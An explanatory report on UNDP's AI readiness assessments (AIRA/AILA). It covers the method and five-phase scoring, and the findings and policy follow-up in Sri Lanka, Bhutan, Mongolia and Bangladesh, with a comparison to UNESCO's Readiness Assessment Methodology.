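# UNDP AI Readiness Assessments in Asia-Pacific Countries

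## What does UNDP's assessment measure, and how is it carried out?

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), the UN's lead agency for international development, has offered governments an assessment of how prepared they are for artificial intelligence since 2023. UNDP first called the tool the AI Readiness Assessment (AIRA) and now calls it the AI Landscape Assessment (AILA). In Asia and the Pacific, Sri Lanka, Bhutan, Viet Nam and Mongolia have each gone through one. UNDP and its local partners survey civil servants, interview people who know the country well, score the country on a five-step scale and write a report with recommendations. Sri Lanka and Bhutan drew on their assessments when writing their national AI strategies, which are published government plans for developing, using and governing AI.

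### What "AI readiness" means, and why a government would ask

UNDP (2023) introduced the tool in a short paper in January 2023. It defined AI readiness as how well prepared a government is to gain from AI while limiting the risks. The paper described two roles for government: enabling AI in the wider economy through strategies, policies and regulations, and using AI in its own offices and public services. A government can be prepared for one role but not the other. For example, a ministry may draft a good AI law but employ nobody who can judge whether an AI system is useful.

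*Empowering Global Development*, a UNDP slide presentation from about the same time, adds "ethically" to the definition and promises a "whole-of-society analysis" as well as a picture of the government. So it was somewhat unclear from the start what UNDP was measuring. The definition is about governments, but much of what goes into the score, such as mobile networks, workforce skills and start-up funding, concerns the country as a whole.

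To encourage governments to take part, UNDP argued that the pandemic showed they must prepare better for disruption, and promised advantages in trade, productivity and security. These arguments were largely promotional. In practice, a government usually takes part because it wants an AI strategy and does not know how prepared it is. UNDP offered to help governments with a strategy check their progress, and to help those still drafting one refine its aims. A government with no strategy might learn that its existing work on digital infrastructure or science degrees already counted towards readiness.

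Kanaka Herath, then Sri Lanka's state minister of technology, said on the web page for UNDP's *Artificial Intelligence Landscape Assessment* that the government had already set up a committee to write its AI strategy and wanted to know where the country stood. On the same page, UNDP promotes the assessment's "political value" as well as its technical insight. A minister who wants money for data centres or training can cite a UN assessment, and being able to do so may matter as much as the findings.

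UNDP lets the government decide which parts of the economy and which public services matter most for AI, and uses the assessment process to help officials do so.

### Where the tool came from

UNDP developed the theory behind the assessment with Oxford Insights, a British consultancy best known for its Government AI Readiness Index, which compares governments worldwide on a common set of indicators. The index's 2025 edition covers 195 countries. UNDP's tool also treats readiness as a set of parts that can be scored, but it assesses one country at a time and depends on people in that country. In the 2023 paper, UNDP described it as a survey delivered in a workshop, with a questionnaire to help officials "self-evaluate" their government.

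By April of that year, UNDP's *Are countries ready for AI?* (2023) described the approach more fully, as a "qualitative" one that combines surveys, workshops with civil servants and interviews with key informants, who are chosen for their knowledge of the subject. UNDP still uses this combination, although the balance between the methods seems to vary from country to country.

### From the request to the report

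An assessment begins with a request. *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026), UNDP's review of the assessments completed so far, attributes them to government demand and to the agency's own programme priorities in each country. In Europe and Central Asia, according to UNDP's *Making AI work for human development*, the agency asked its country offices where they wanted support, and the assessment was one of five options.

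The team then reads existing material on the country, before or alongside its work with officials. According to UNDP's early slides, a kick-off workshop refreshes officials' knowledge of the AI concepts they will need and explains the theory of the assessment. An online workshop launches the survey, where participants can fill it in and ask the UNDP team questions. Meanwhile, the team interviews policy experts, AI experts and specialists from UNDP's country office to learn things about the country that a standard questionnaire would miss.

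UNDP's *Advancing AI and Data for Sustainable Development in Bhutan* (2024) is an account of one assessment by an analyst from UNDP's Chief Digital Office, who travelled to Bhutan to run the workshop with the GovTech Agency, the government's technology body. Over 30 civil servants from various ministries attended, discussed core AI concepts and received the survey, which got a little over 30 responses. The analyst and a colleague from UNDP Bhutan then held interviews and focus groups with more than 20 groups of stakeholders in the capital, Thimphu. These included seven ministries, three academic institutions, five private companies and the Bhutan AI Society, a grassroots organisation concerned with the ethical use of AI.

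The survey had thirty-odd responses, which is small even for a country with a small civil service, and the respondents were rating their own employer. The interviews bring in outsiders, but they also make the result depend more on the judgement of the people who conduct them and write them up.

Guatemala's assessment, which began in 2025, followed a different process. Joint SDG Fund's *Guatemala Advances Toward Inclusive and Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a day of discussion among ten experts, followed the next day by a national workshop. The workshop brought together 56 people from 35 institutions, including public bodies, technology and finance companies, universities and civil society groups. The account mentions data analysis and consultations but no survey of officials.

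After the evidence is collected, UNDP scores each dimension and sub-dimension of the assessment and presents the scores in interactive charts. The slides do not explain how UNDP converts interview remarks into scores or weights them against survey answers. UNDP then writes a report with policy recommendations, the government validates it, and the two meet online to discuss next steps. UNDP also aims to produce action plans for all government institutions, which is ambitious for one report. In Bhutan, the report appeared on UNDP's website about eight months after the workshop.

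UNDP's slides for Europe and Central Asia describe the assessment as an "entry point" to deeper support with implementation. UNDP separately offers help with drafting AI strategies and training officials, so a government that commissions an assessment can also get some of the help it needs to address the findings from UNDP.

### The three original pillars

UNDP divides readiness into three pillars: the government's role as an enabler of AI, its role as a user of AI, and ethical AI. Each pillar has its own dimensions.

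The dimensions of ethical AI are safety, transparency, accountability and inclusivity. For the two government pillars, enabler and user, the slides list innovation, vision, technology, infrastructure, data and skills, with data and skills appearing twice. The repetition makes sense because a country needs enough trained people for an AI industry to grow, while a ministry needs its own staff who can commission an AI system and check how well it works. Infrastructure and innovation fit best under the enabler pillar. Vision is harder to place because one UNDP description of the tool lists setting a clear vision among the government's tasks as an enabler, but in Montenegro's assessment the lack of a national AI strategy counts against the government as a user.

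Neither the 2023 paper nor the slides print a question from the survey, but the findings give a fair idea of the ground it covers. Montenegro is the most useful case because a summary of UNDP's *The Artificial Intelligence Landscape Assessment (AILA)* for that country gives a score and reasons for every pillar:

- On government as a user, the assessors found that officials' use of AI was limited and mostly a matter of individuals turning to tools such as ChatGPT. The state had no procurement system designed for AI and little capacity to develop its own.
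- On government as an enabler, they weighed good mobile coverage and innovation funding against weak rural infrastructure, a shortage of technical skills, and data policies that looked better on paper than in practice.
- On ethical AI, they looked for ways to challenge a decision made by an algorithm, for ethics audits and for measures on gender and inclusion. They found all of these underdeveloped.

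### The five phases and the scores

UNDP places a country in one of five phases overall and for each pillar. The UN Innovation Network's *Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment (AIRA) 2024*, a summary of the Bhutan report, lists the phases in order: basic, opportunistic, systematic, differentiating and transformational.

Published results show what the labels mean in practice. Guatemala's rules for AI were rated basic because the country had no clear regulatory or governance frameworks. The country as a whole was rated opportunistic because people in government were trying AI, but in isolated efforts without national coordination. Montenegro's government was rated systematic as a user of AI, which meant that its preparation was early but coordinated. It was rated differentiating as an enabler of AI because it was already building up infrastructure, skills and funding.

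The labels correspond to scores out of 5. Montenegro received 1.4 for ethical AI (opportunistic), 2.4 as a user (systematic) and 3.2 as an enabler (differentiating). Guatemala's overall score was 2.0 (opportunistic), and Mongolia's was 3.0 ("systematization"). UNDP's web page on the assessment does not give the cut-offs between phases. If UNDP has published them, they are most likely in the methodology note available for download on that page. They can also be partly inferred from the scores.

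Suppose the scale ran from 1 to 5 and UNDP cut it into five equal bands. Each band would be 0.8 points wide, the basic phase would run up to 1.8, and Montenegro's 1.4 would be basic. UNDP called it opportunistic. Rounding to the nearest whole number fails on the same score, since 1.4 rounds down to 1. What does fit Montenegro is a scale from 0 to 5 with bands one point wide:

| Score | Implied phase |
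|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | Basic |
| Above 1, up to 2 | Opportunistic |
| Above 2, up to 3 | Systematic |
| Above 3, up to 4 | Differentiating |
| Above 4, up to 5 | Transformational |

On this reading, rounding a score up gives the phase number, and Guatemala's 2.0 and Mongolia's 3.0, which fall exactly on a boundary, take the lower label. Montenegro's 3.2 as an enabler puts it in the fourth of five phases, which sounds much better than a score of 3.2 out of 5.

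Guatemala's overall score of 2.0, however, is higher than the table allows if UNDP averages the pillars. Guatemala was basic in one pillar and opportunistic in the other two, so by the table its pillar scores could have been no higher than 1, 2 and 2, which average about 1.7. Either UNDP does not average the pillars, or it changed the scale between Montenegro's assessment in 2024 and Guatemala's in 2025, perhaps to one on which the opportunistic phase starts at 2.0. Mongolia's 3.0 would fit that scale just as well. A scale from 0 to 5 is therefore the best guess for the earlier assessments, but the scale for the later ones is unclear. Until the cut-offs are clear, it is safer to read a country's phase together with the reasons for it than to compare decimals between countries.

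GovTech Agency's *Bhutan National AI Strategy* (2025) aims to address gaps that UNDP's assessment had identified, but it states Bhutan's level on a different scale, the AI maturity model of the research firm Gartner. Bhutan is at Gartner's "active" stage and hopes to reach "systemic" by the end of its current five-year plan. The systemic stage, the fourth level of Gartner's model, is also easy to confuse with UNDP's "systematic" phase, which is the third of five.

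### From AIRA to AILA

UNDP changed the assessment's name from AIRA to AILA before it changed the content. Montenegro's report uses the new name with the old pillars, as does Viet Nam's, published in April 2025. UNDP has also applied the new name to older work. Its current page dates the launch of AILA to 2024, although the agency was describing the tool in January 2023, and "[AILA]" has been inserted in place of the minister's own words in Herath's statement about Sri Lanka. An AIRA and an AILA for the same country may therefore be the same assessment.

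The newer pillars are AI ecosystem, AI for government, and AI regulation and ethics. AI for government changed the least and is close to the old "government as a user". It covers how well the state can use AI in services and policymaking, and whether it has the leadership and digital systems to do so.

The "AI ecosystem" part of the assessment covers data, skills and infrastructure, which were previously under "government as an enabler". Assessors now examine the country's conditions for AI rather than what the government does to create them. They also consider sustainability, which is a new topic. This led assessors in Guatemala to note that nobody was yet giving priority to clean energy for AI infrastructure, despite the country's strong potential for renewable power.

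The 2023 definition treated regulation as part of the government's work as an enabler, but regulation now falls under ethics. The lack of an AI law would once have counted among a country's enabling conditions. It now counts against the ethics pillar, as happened in Guatemala. Low ethics scores from 2024 and 2026 may therefore reflect different failings. UNDP's general page on its AI work still lists the old pillars under the new name.

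UNDP now describes the tool as modular and says it draws on global indicators, not only the views of experts and stakeholders. UNDP presents the assessment as a complement to the Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM) of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency.

### Which countries in Asia and the Pacific

Four countries in the region have had an assessment that UNDP clearly identifies as its own.

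| Country | Original name of the tool | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| Sri Lanka | AIRA, in the first group of countries, around 2023 | Findings fed into the national AI strategy |
| Bhutan | AIRA, 2024 | Report published January 2025 |
| Viet Nam | AILA | Report published April 2025 |
| Mongolia | AILA | UNDP publication page, August 2025 |

UNDP produced its *Artificial Intelligence Landscape Assessment (AILA)* (2025) for Viet Nam jointly with the Institute for Policy Studies and Media Development, a Vietnamese research body. It conducted its *Artificial Intelligence Landscape Assessment of Mongolia* (2025) with the Mongolian government.

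UNDP may have carried out other assessments in the region. By July 2026 it had completed 26 worldwide and had ten more under way, but its review of them does not go country by country. The *Bangladesh Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025) is on UNDP's website but is part of UNESCO's assessment work rather than UNDP's. The Philippines completed an AI readiness assessment in 2026, according to UNDP's *Turning AI into a Force for Competitiveness in the Philippines*, but UNDP does not identify it there as an AILA.

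UNDP's flagship report, *The Next Great Divergence* (2026), examines how AI could widen inequality between countries, with a focus on Asia and the Pacific. UNDP's summary of the report does not mention the readiness assessments, but the agency's country offices linked the two when they presented the report in their own countries. In Viet Nam, UNDP's *AI could widen global inequalities* added findings from the national assessment to the regional argument. In Mongolia, UNDP (2026) presented the report alongside a high-level discussion of the country's own AI readiness.

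UNDP lists its similarly named Digital Readiness Assessment as a separate product from its AI assessment, for governments planning their digital transformation in general. UNDP's *The Pacific's Stake in Shaping AI's Future* (2026) describes Digital Readiness Assessments in Tonga, Fiji, Samoa and Vanuatu. These may well help countries prepare for AI, as UNDP argues they have in the Pacific, but they do not place a country on the five-phase AI scale.

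## What did the assessments of Sri Lanka, Bhutan and Mongolia find, and what did the governments do?

Sri Lanka, Bhutan and Mongolia each drafted a national AI strategy around the time of their assessment, and in each case UNDP or the government has said that the assessment informed the strategy. Sri Lanka's draft credits two observations to UNDP, and Bhutan's strategy credits the assessment in general terms. For Mongolia, the claim comes from UNDP. All three governments were working on their strategies before UNDP published anything, so a measure that matches a UNDP finding did not necessarily come from the assessment.

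### Sri Lanka

In 2023 Sri Lanka's President Ranil Wickremesinghe appointed a committee to write an AI strategy, with members from government, business, universities, civil society and UNDP. UNDP's *Stepping into the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) says the agency launched the assessment as a committee member, to provide input to the strategy. The journalist Tharushi Weerasinghe reported in *UNDP begins Sri Lanka AI readiness assessment* that the government launched it with UNDP. In both accounts the findings were meant for the committee, so UNDP was advising a group it belonged to.

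Staff from UNDP's Chief Digital Office visited in the third week of October 2023. More than 80 officials from many ministries and departments attended the workshop that opened the survey. The team also interviewed people outside government, including academics, development agencies and companies. These interviews provided a check on the survey, which recorded officials' views of their own government.

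UNDP does not seem to have published a score or a full report for Sri Lanka. The committee's first major product was a white paper in March 2024, which analysed the state of AI in the country and outlined a vision. Sri Lanka's Ministry of Technology released the draft strategy, *AI Sri Lanka 2028* (2024), in July. In the foreword, the committee's chair, Romesh Ranawana, says the strategy grew out of the white paper and later consultations. He thanks UNDP at some length but does not mention the assessment, which appears only in the chapter on Sri Lanka's readiness, as a "forthcoming" report with two preliminary findings.

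State and private universities had begun to offer degrees in AI. But the government had spent too little on maintenance, so frequent outages and a lack of storage on its cloud had slowed the move to digital services. A government in this position needs a budget for upkeep at least as much as it needs new equipment.

The committee only partly followed this suggestion. Its main infrastructure measures were guidelines to help agencies use foreign cloud services, bulk discounts from cloud providers, and a design for a new energy-efficient national cloud. It promised maintenance standards for AI systems, but none of its main measures funded the upkeep of the existing government cloud. It did more on degrees, planning new AI courses and, later, accreditation standards.

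The rest of the readiness chapter relies mostly on public rankings. Sri Lanka came 95th of 193 countries in Oxford Insights' 2023 index, up ten places. The Ministry of Technology attributed the rise mainly to the government saying it was developing an AI strategy. The Global Data Barometer, an international study of how countries manage and share data, ranked Sri Lanka last of 15 economies in South and East Asia for putting key datasets online in usable form. The draft also says that Sri Lanka has too few advanced AI engineers, a shortage made worse by emigration, and no framework for AI ethics. UNDP's assessors may well have found the same things, but the draft does not credit them.

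The draft also describes the government as "an enabler, regulator, and user of AI", which is close to the wording of UNDP's two government pillars. The similarity is probably not a coincidence, since the "penholder" who compiled the text was a UNDP consultant. On UNDP's page about the tool, a member of its Sri Lanka office says the assessment's insights "significantly contributed" to the strategy. This is plausible, since people who worked on both would have carried over ideas without citing them. But the statement is not independent evidence, because UNDP worked on both the assessment and the strategy.

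For its first year, the strategy called for a National Centre for AI, a framework for responsible AI, a data governance framework and pilot projects in priority sectors. According to the ministry, the 2024 budget set aside 1.5 billion rupees for AI. Weerasinghe, in *New National Artificial Intelligence Strategy aligns with national and international best practices*, put the figure at 1 billion and reported that the government had launched the strategy in September 2024. Ranawana had asked for several months of public consultation before adoption, so it is unclear whether the launched text was final.

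A new president took office that same month. Ranawana, now chair of an AI Advisory Committee, later told The Morning, a Sri Lankan newspaper, that the committee was already carrying out a national AI strategy under the president's chief adviser on the digital economy. A white paper on regulation was due within two to three months. UNDP, however, described its continuing support as help with formulating the strategy. The work therefore continued under the new government, but the two accounts differ on whether the strategy was finished.

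### Bhutan

Bhutan's assessment is better documented. UNDP and the GovTech Agency ran a workshop, interviews and a survey of just over 30 respondents in 2024, and the report came out on 27 January 2025. The government treats the report as partly its own, and the GovTech Agency lists it first on its *Publications* page.

In its summary of the report, UNDP says Bhutan has strong digital infrastructure and policy foundations, which belong mainly to the "government as enabler" pillar. It also identifies gaps in skills, limited funding and the lack of a comprehensive framework for ethical AI. The summary includes no scores or phases.

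Two weeks later, the national broadcaster, BBS, gave more detail in *UNDP highlights Bhutan’s AI challenges in new report* (2025). According to BBS, the assessors found that Bhutan had no undergraduate programmes in AI, machine learning, software development or data science, and that efforts to introduce AI courses were at an early stage. Government agencies and private companies had difficulty trying out AI systems because they lacked money. According to UNDP's *Bhutan trains women civil servants to lead gender-inclusive digital transformation* (2025), the assessment also found that women and other vulnerable groups had little part in planning or designing AI, or in decisions about it.

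The finding about degrees seems to conflict with the National AI Strategy, which GovTech Agency published later in 2025. According to the strategy, three colleges offer courses in data science and AI specialisation, and schools teach the programming language Python from grade 9. The colleges may have started these courses after the assessors visited, or the assessors may have counted only full degrees. In either case, Bhutan had few graduates, and the strategy also reports a shortage of AI experts.

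UNDP's four main recommendations are to develop a national AI strategy, strengthen data governance, build capacity and raise public awareness. BBS's account gives the same list, except that it has an ethical framework instead of public awareness. Each of the five recommendations across the two lists has a counterpart in the strategy.

| Recommendation | What the strategy contains | What was already under way |
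|---|---|---|
| Develop a national AI strategy | The strategy itself | GovTech was drafting it by February 2025 |
| Strengthen data governance | A national data governance framework and platforms for storing and sharing data | GovTech was setting up a central data-sharing platform, and there was a baseline study of data governance from 2024 |
| Build capacity | AI in school and university curricula, training, and measures to keep skilled people in Bhutan | Government training and some college courses |
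| Raise public awareness | AI literacy and awareness programmes for everyone | Training for citizens in digital services, though not in AI specifically |
| Create an ethical framework | National guidelines for ethical AI and a national governing body | Some teaching of AI ethics |

GovTech says in the executive summary that the strategy "directly addresses the critical gaps and challenges" that the assessment identified, but does not say which measure addresses which gap. The assessment's influence is clearest in the summary's reference to "significant gaps in Ethical AI", which uses the name of UNDP's pillar. The summary also describes the government as an enabler and a user of AI, so GovTech evidently adopted UNDP's way of dividing up the subject.

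The case is weaker for the strategy and the data platform. Only two weeks after the report came out, GovTech officials told BBS that they were already working on both. Both also appear in the agency's plan for the five years to 2029, as activities meant to raise the country's AI maturity. Still, GovTech had been working with UNDP on the assessment since at least the previous spring, and its staff could have learned from the interviews and drafts long before publication. The assessment most likely shaped and supported plans that GovTech already had.

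Much of the strategy has no obvious source in the assessment. It sets out uses of AI in eight areas, including farming, tourism, health and the preservation of Dzongkha, the national language. GovTech consulted about 50 organisations on the strategy, including the National Commission for Women and Children, but none of the actions listed under the strategy's seven "enablers" is aimed specifically at women.

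When GovTech wrote the strategy, Bhutan still had no dedicated budget for AI projects. The agency acknowledges this and proposes to "allocate AI funding", but gives no amount. A midterm review in 2026 showed that a shortage of money had held back a related programme, which trains citizens to use digital services. According to The Bhutan Live's *GovTech Scales Back Ambitions, Cuts Digital Skills Goal by 75%*, GovTech had asked for 910 million ngultrum and received 290 million. It had trained around 7,000 people and proposed to lower its target from 400,000 to 100,000. AI literacy for everyone will presumably compete for the same money.

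Bhutan's progress since the assessment is hard to measure, partly because GovTech tracks it on Gartner's maturity model instead of UNDP's phases. GovTech's documents also give different starting points. The five-year plan (GovTech Agency, 2025) puts the country at level 1, "aware", while the strategy puts it at "active", which is level 2. Both set a target of level 4 by the end of the plan.

The midterm review put Bhutan at level 2, which is one level above the plan's baseline but the same level given in the strategy. The country has about three years left to rise two more levels. UNDP's assessment cannot show whether Bhutan has progressed unless someone repeats it. The Royal Civil Service Commission and GovTech Agency's *AI Skills Assessment Report* (2025) describes a later survey of 2,757 civil servants, but that survey covered only part of what UNDP assessed.

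### Mongolia

According to UNDP's *Navigating the Next Great Divergence* (2025), the Mongolian government asked UNDP whether AI could help the country leap ahead without creating new inequalities, though this may be a polished version of the request. At the time, the Ministry of Digital Development, Innovation and Communications was preparing a national strategy on AI and big data and wanted evidence for it.

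The ministry and UNDP opened the assessment on 15 January 2025 with a workshop for ministries and other public institutions. UNDP (2025) announced that the team would use the three original pillars and draw on desk research, public data, surveys, workshops and its own analysis. It did not list key informant interviews, which had been prominent in Sri Lanka and Bhutan. The ministry and UNDP did consult companies, universities and civil society groups over the following months, and these consultations informed both the assessment and the strategy.

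Mongolia scored 3.0 out of 5 overall. UNDP's *AI and Mongolia* (2025) interprets this to mean that the basic systems were in place but needed strengthening before the country could use AI widely and responsibly. It describes the strengths and weaknesses behind the score but does not break the score down by pillar.

Mongolia's middling overall score combined uneven results. It did best on digital infrastructure, largely because of E-Mongolia, an online platform that gives people access to more than 1,200 public services. Its weaknesses were a shortage of AI specialists, too little high-performance computing, fragmented data, and gaps in ethics and regulation. A country can have a good service platform despite these weaknesses, because a ministry can put a permit application online with ordinary servers and programmers. An AI system that predicts livestock losses, for example, would require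 specialists, much more computing power, compatible records from different agencies, and rules about who is responsible for a wrong prediction.

In the same article, UNDP suggests that Mongolia serve herders and remote settlements with small AI models that can run on local devices with a poor internet connection. These would be used for teaching, telemedicine and monitoring livestock. It also proposes AI tools to predict drought and plan pasture rotation. To reduce emigration, it suggests research fellowships, remote jobs and incentives for skilled people to return. UNDP presents these ideas as opportunities and does not say whether they come from the assessment's formal recommendations.

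Alongside the assessment, UNDP and the ministry commissioned an exercise in imagining Mongolia in 2050. It produced four scenarios with different uses of AI, each with its own risks and rewards. They range from "Digital Airag", a cultural renaissance named after the national drink of fermented mare's milk, to "Algorithmic Arid", in which Mongolia leads in climate technology. The scenarios were meant to help people discuss what they wanted from AI, which a readiness score does not measure. They are not forecasts, and nobody scored them for likelihood.

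The government held a national conference on the strategy in February 2025, a month after the assessment began. By 8 June, UNDP was describing the strategy's text as final and ready to go to parliament, but did not post the assessment report until 15 August. If the findings shaped the strategy, as UNDP says they did, they must have done so through drafts, presentations and meetings.

UNDP says the strategy has four goals, with projects and dedicated financing. The government plans to train 60,000 civil servants, build 50 AI applications for health, mining and its own work, and set up a national AI cluster centre to support research. The centre could help with the shortage of specialists that the assessment found, and perhaps with computing if it has its own machines. Training civil servants produces better users of AI, but not the engineers the assessors found lacking. UNDP also says that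 data governance and privacy were part of the plan from the start, but it does not name a law or standard that would close the gaps in regulation, or link any goal to a specific finding.

The Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (GCSCC) at the University of Oxford was also assessing Mongolia's readiness at the time. In February 2025 it tried out a new measure of how prepared the country was for the cybersecurity side of AI, and gave the government a report with recommendations. GCSCC's *Reviewing the Impacts of National AI Readiness Assessments* cites local stakeholders who say that the trial helped to make AI a policy priority, and it lists national AI strategy among the areas of impact. Both UNDP and GCSCC may be right about their influence, but each is judging the effect of its own work, and no independent account separates the two.

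It is also unclear whether the strategy is in force. In December 2025 UNDP said it had been finalised that year, but a month later UNDP (2026) referred to "ongoing efforts toward" a national AI strategy in a report on an event in Ulaanbaatar. GCSCC described the strategy as still under development, based on testimonials gathered over the 12 months after its trial. The simplest explanation is that the ministry had finished its text but parliament had not yet approved it by early 2026. By then the government had declared 2026 the "Year of Big Data and AI".

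## How does it relate to UNESCO's methodology, and what did Bangladesh and Viet Nam learn?

UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM) examines how well a country can put internationally agreed ethical principles for AI into practice. UNDP's tool focuses more on how a government can use and support AI, with ethics as one part of that. The two overlap in much of what they assess. In Bangladesh, the two agencies helped launch a single report based on UNESCO's method. In Viet Nam, each agency carried out its own assessment at about the same time.

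### UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology

In November 2021, UNESCO's 193 member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. It sets out principles based on human rights and lists what governments should do to apply them in areas such as gender and the environment. Some countries were much better prepared than others to do this, so paragraph 49 required UNESCO to develop a way for "interested Member States" to assess their readiness. Readiness here means being ready to implement the Recommendation, whereas UNDP defines it as being ready to gain from AI.

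According to the *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023), UNESCO staff drafted the method and a group of more than 20 experts helped refine it. UNESCO launched it in Prague on 13 December 2022, a few weeks before UNDP published its first paper on its own tool.

The RAM is a long questionnaire divided into five dimensions. Some questions require a number, which UNESCO can often fill in beforehand from public datasets. Others are about a law, a policy or a practice.

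| Dimension | Example of a quantitative question | Example of a qualitative question |
|---|---|---|
| Legal and regulatory | Score on a cybersecurity index | Can courts or regulators demand information about how an AI system works? |
| Social and cultural | Gender gap in internet use | Is there data to train AI in the country's indigenous languages? |
| Scientific and educational | AI publications per person | Are there courses on AI ethics for the general public? |
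| Economic | Share of job vacancies that require AI skills | Is there a strategy for AI's effects on the labour market? |
| Technological and infrastructural | Distance to the nearest data centre | Does the government document its quality checks on data? |

Trịnh (2026), in *Đánh giá mức độ sẵn sàng về trí tuệ nhân tạo (AI)*, counts more than 180 indicators. Some are of doubtful use, such as the number of "Kaggle grandmasters" per person. These are top-ranked users of a data science website, and many small countries will have none.

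The questions about laws and policies are better because they go beyond whether a document exists. If a country has an AI strategy, the team must also find out whether the strategy has a budget, an implementation plan and monitoring, and whether anyone has checked that it works. Bhutan's strategy would do badly on the question about budgets.

An independent consultant or research organisation conducts the assessment with a national team, which ideally includes UNESCO staff, several ministries, academics, companies and civil society groups. UNESCO trains the team at the start, and a wider group comments on the draft report at a workshop near the end. So officials help answer questions about their own ministries, as in UNDP's survey, but they share the work with outsiders. UNESCO then publishes a country report with a roadmap, and a government can ask for a new assessment later.

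### How the two tools compare

| | UNDP's tool | UNESCO's RAM |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Help a government plan how to use, support and regulate AI | Help a government carry out the 2021 Recommendation |
| Who answers | Civil servants in a survey, plus people chosen for interviews | A consultant and a national team, using laws, documents, public data and consultations |
| Scoring | A score out of 5 and one of five phases | No overall score |
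| Output | A report with recommendations for strategies, policies and investments | A report and a roadmap of institutions and rules to build or improve |

A single UNDP score can hide uneven results, as Mongolia's did. UNESCO's RAM collects scores from other organisations' indices but doesn't combine them into a total, so a reader has to work through the findings to learn how the country is doing. UNESCO says the aim is not to rank countries, although it leaves open comparing them on particular topics.

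The tools also differ in how they cover government. UNDP devotes a whole pillar to the state's own use of AI. The RAM covers rules for buying AI systems, digital training for public employees and whether people are told when AI makes decisions about them. It does not cover how many ministries use AI or whether AI has improved their work. It does, however, include detailed questions on minority languages, cultural heritage and the water and energy that AI consumes.

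UNESCO's influence on UNDP's tool is clearest in the ethics pillar, which UNDP says is "guided by the normative framework promoted by UNESCO". UNDP also says it developed the tool within a UN inter-agency working group on AI. On its web page for the assessment, UNDP calls its tool and UNESCO's complementary and refers to a "joint collaboration" with UNESCO, but does not describe any terms. The two agencies therefore share principles and have done some joint work, and they may also have a formal agreement.

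The UNDP and UNESCO tools complement each other where they differ, but both cover data, skills, infrastructure and regulation, so a government that uses both will answer some questions twice.

UNESCO produced the readiness reports on India and the Maldives, and in India it worked with the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, according to Adda247's *UNESCO and MeitY Partner on AI Readiness Assessment in India*.

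### Bangladesh

Bangladesh's government changed during the assessment. In July 2024 the country's ICT Division, UNESCO and a2i, a government digital programme, held a national consultation. Bangla Outlook's *National consultation held to assess AI readiness of Bangladesh* (2024) reports that officials, academics, companies and civil society groups attended, and that experts from UNDP and the World Bank spoke. An uprising removed the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, that summer, and the interim government that followed launched the finished report in November 2025.

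The ICT Division, a2i, UNESCO and UNDP organised the launch together, and the European Union sent a representative. UNDP probably had a smaller part in the research. The catalogue entry for an April draft, UNESCO's *Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025), lists UNESCO as the only author.

According to BSS's *First national AI readiness assessment report unveiled* (2025), the assessors found a strong foundation in digital government and high public confidence in its services. They also found problems that would limit who could benefit from AI:

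- Internet connections and electricity were unreliable outside Dhaka.
- There was a long-standing digital divide between towns and the countryside. The New Nation's *Nat’l AI based report launched* adds a persistent gap between men and women.
- The country had little high-performance computing.
- It was short of specialists in AI, cybersecurity and data protection, and its safeguards for personal data needed strengthening.

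Reliable electricity matters a great deal for AI in public services, because a farmer who loses power every afternoon cannot rely on an AI advice line, however good the model is.

Wasif (2026) writes in *Bangladesh's AI Moment* that the report contains 15 priority actions. At the launch, Susan Vize, UNESCO's representative in Bangladesh, called for the full participation of girls and women in AI education and work, stronger data protection and cybersecurity, and good datasets in Bangla and for small ethnic communities. Building those datasets is a large job. Wasif writes that only one company, Hishab, was producing large language models in Bangla, which has more than 170 million speakers.

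#### A harsher reading

Zulkarin Jahangir, in *How ready is Bangladesh for the era of AI?*, read the same assessment as evidence that the state was "digitally active" but "operationally inert". Jahangir, an academic at North South University, belongs to AI Ethics Experts Without Borders, a network UNESCO set up partly to help with these assessments, so the criticism does not come from an opponent of the method.

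The criticism covers four areas. Ministries keep data in separate systems that do not work together. There are more mobile subscriptions than people, yet less than half the population makes meaningful use of the internet. The AI policy was still a draft, and ministries coordinated only occasionally. The country had not built large-scale open datasets in Bangla, let alone in minority languages. Jahangir adds that repeated leaks of national identity, health and education data had not led any institution to change how it worked.

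Jahangir wants four things instead of more policies, strategies or task forces: state datasets that people can inspect and challenge, a "sandbox" where AI systems can fail on a small scale, computing capacity under national control, and investment in Bangla and minority languages. Most of these would need a policy, but the complaint about plans that aren't carried out is reasonable. Bangladesh drafted an AI strategy with detailed roadmaps in 2019 and 2020, and Wasif says almost none of it was implemented.

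Jahangir also writes that the assessment "signals declining trust in public digital systems", whereas the launch coverage reported high trust. The New Nation worked from a press release, and BSS's wording is so similar that the two probably count as one source. None of the three gives a figure or a year.

Both claims could be true. Trust can be high and still be falling, and people may like a government website but doubt that the state will keep their data safe. The RAM's standard question on trust in government websites and apps refers assessors to the 2022 edition of an international index. If the Bangladesh team used that figure, it was already old by the launch and could not show whether trust had since fallen. The disagreement remains unresolved, and "high public trust" is a weak basis for policy without a figure and a date.

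#### Evidence from universities and companies

*Bangladesh's AI Readiness* (Sultana, Samad and colleagues, 2026) examines AI education and its links with industry, drawing on a review of 35 university programmes in computing and related subjects and interviews with 59 people. It finds outdated courses, too little computing power, few chances for lecturers to update their skills, large gender gaps and almost no teaching of AI ethics.

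The study's subtitle lists government among its perspectives, but the 59 interviewees were 25 students, 9 lecturers and 25 people in industry, with no officials. Only 11 were women. The study also reports interviews of 45 to 60 minutes each but only about six hours of recordings in total, when 59 such interviews would have produced more than 40. The review of courses is probably stronger evidence than the interviews.

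These findings closely match Wasif's description of the UNESCO report, which mentions outdated curricula, a shortage of AI chips, severe gender disparities and ethics teaching that is "nearly absent". The match would be stronger confirmation if the study were more independent of UNESCO, but Jahangir co-wrote it and belongs to UNESCO's network, and the researchers based their interviews partly on a UNESCO framework. The study is most useful for its detail about universities, which a national assessment can cover only briefly.

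#### What the government did next

At the launch, the ICT Division's secretary said the report was important for finalising the national AI policy. By January 2026 the division was taking comments on a draft policy for 2026 to 2030. The draft would ban social scoring and real-time biometric surveillance in public places, and require impact assessments for high-risk systems.

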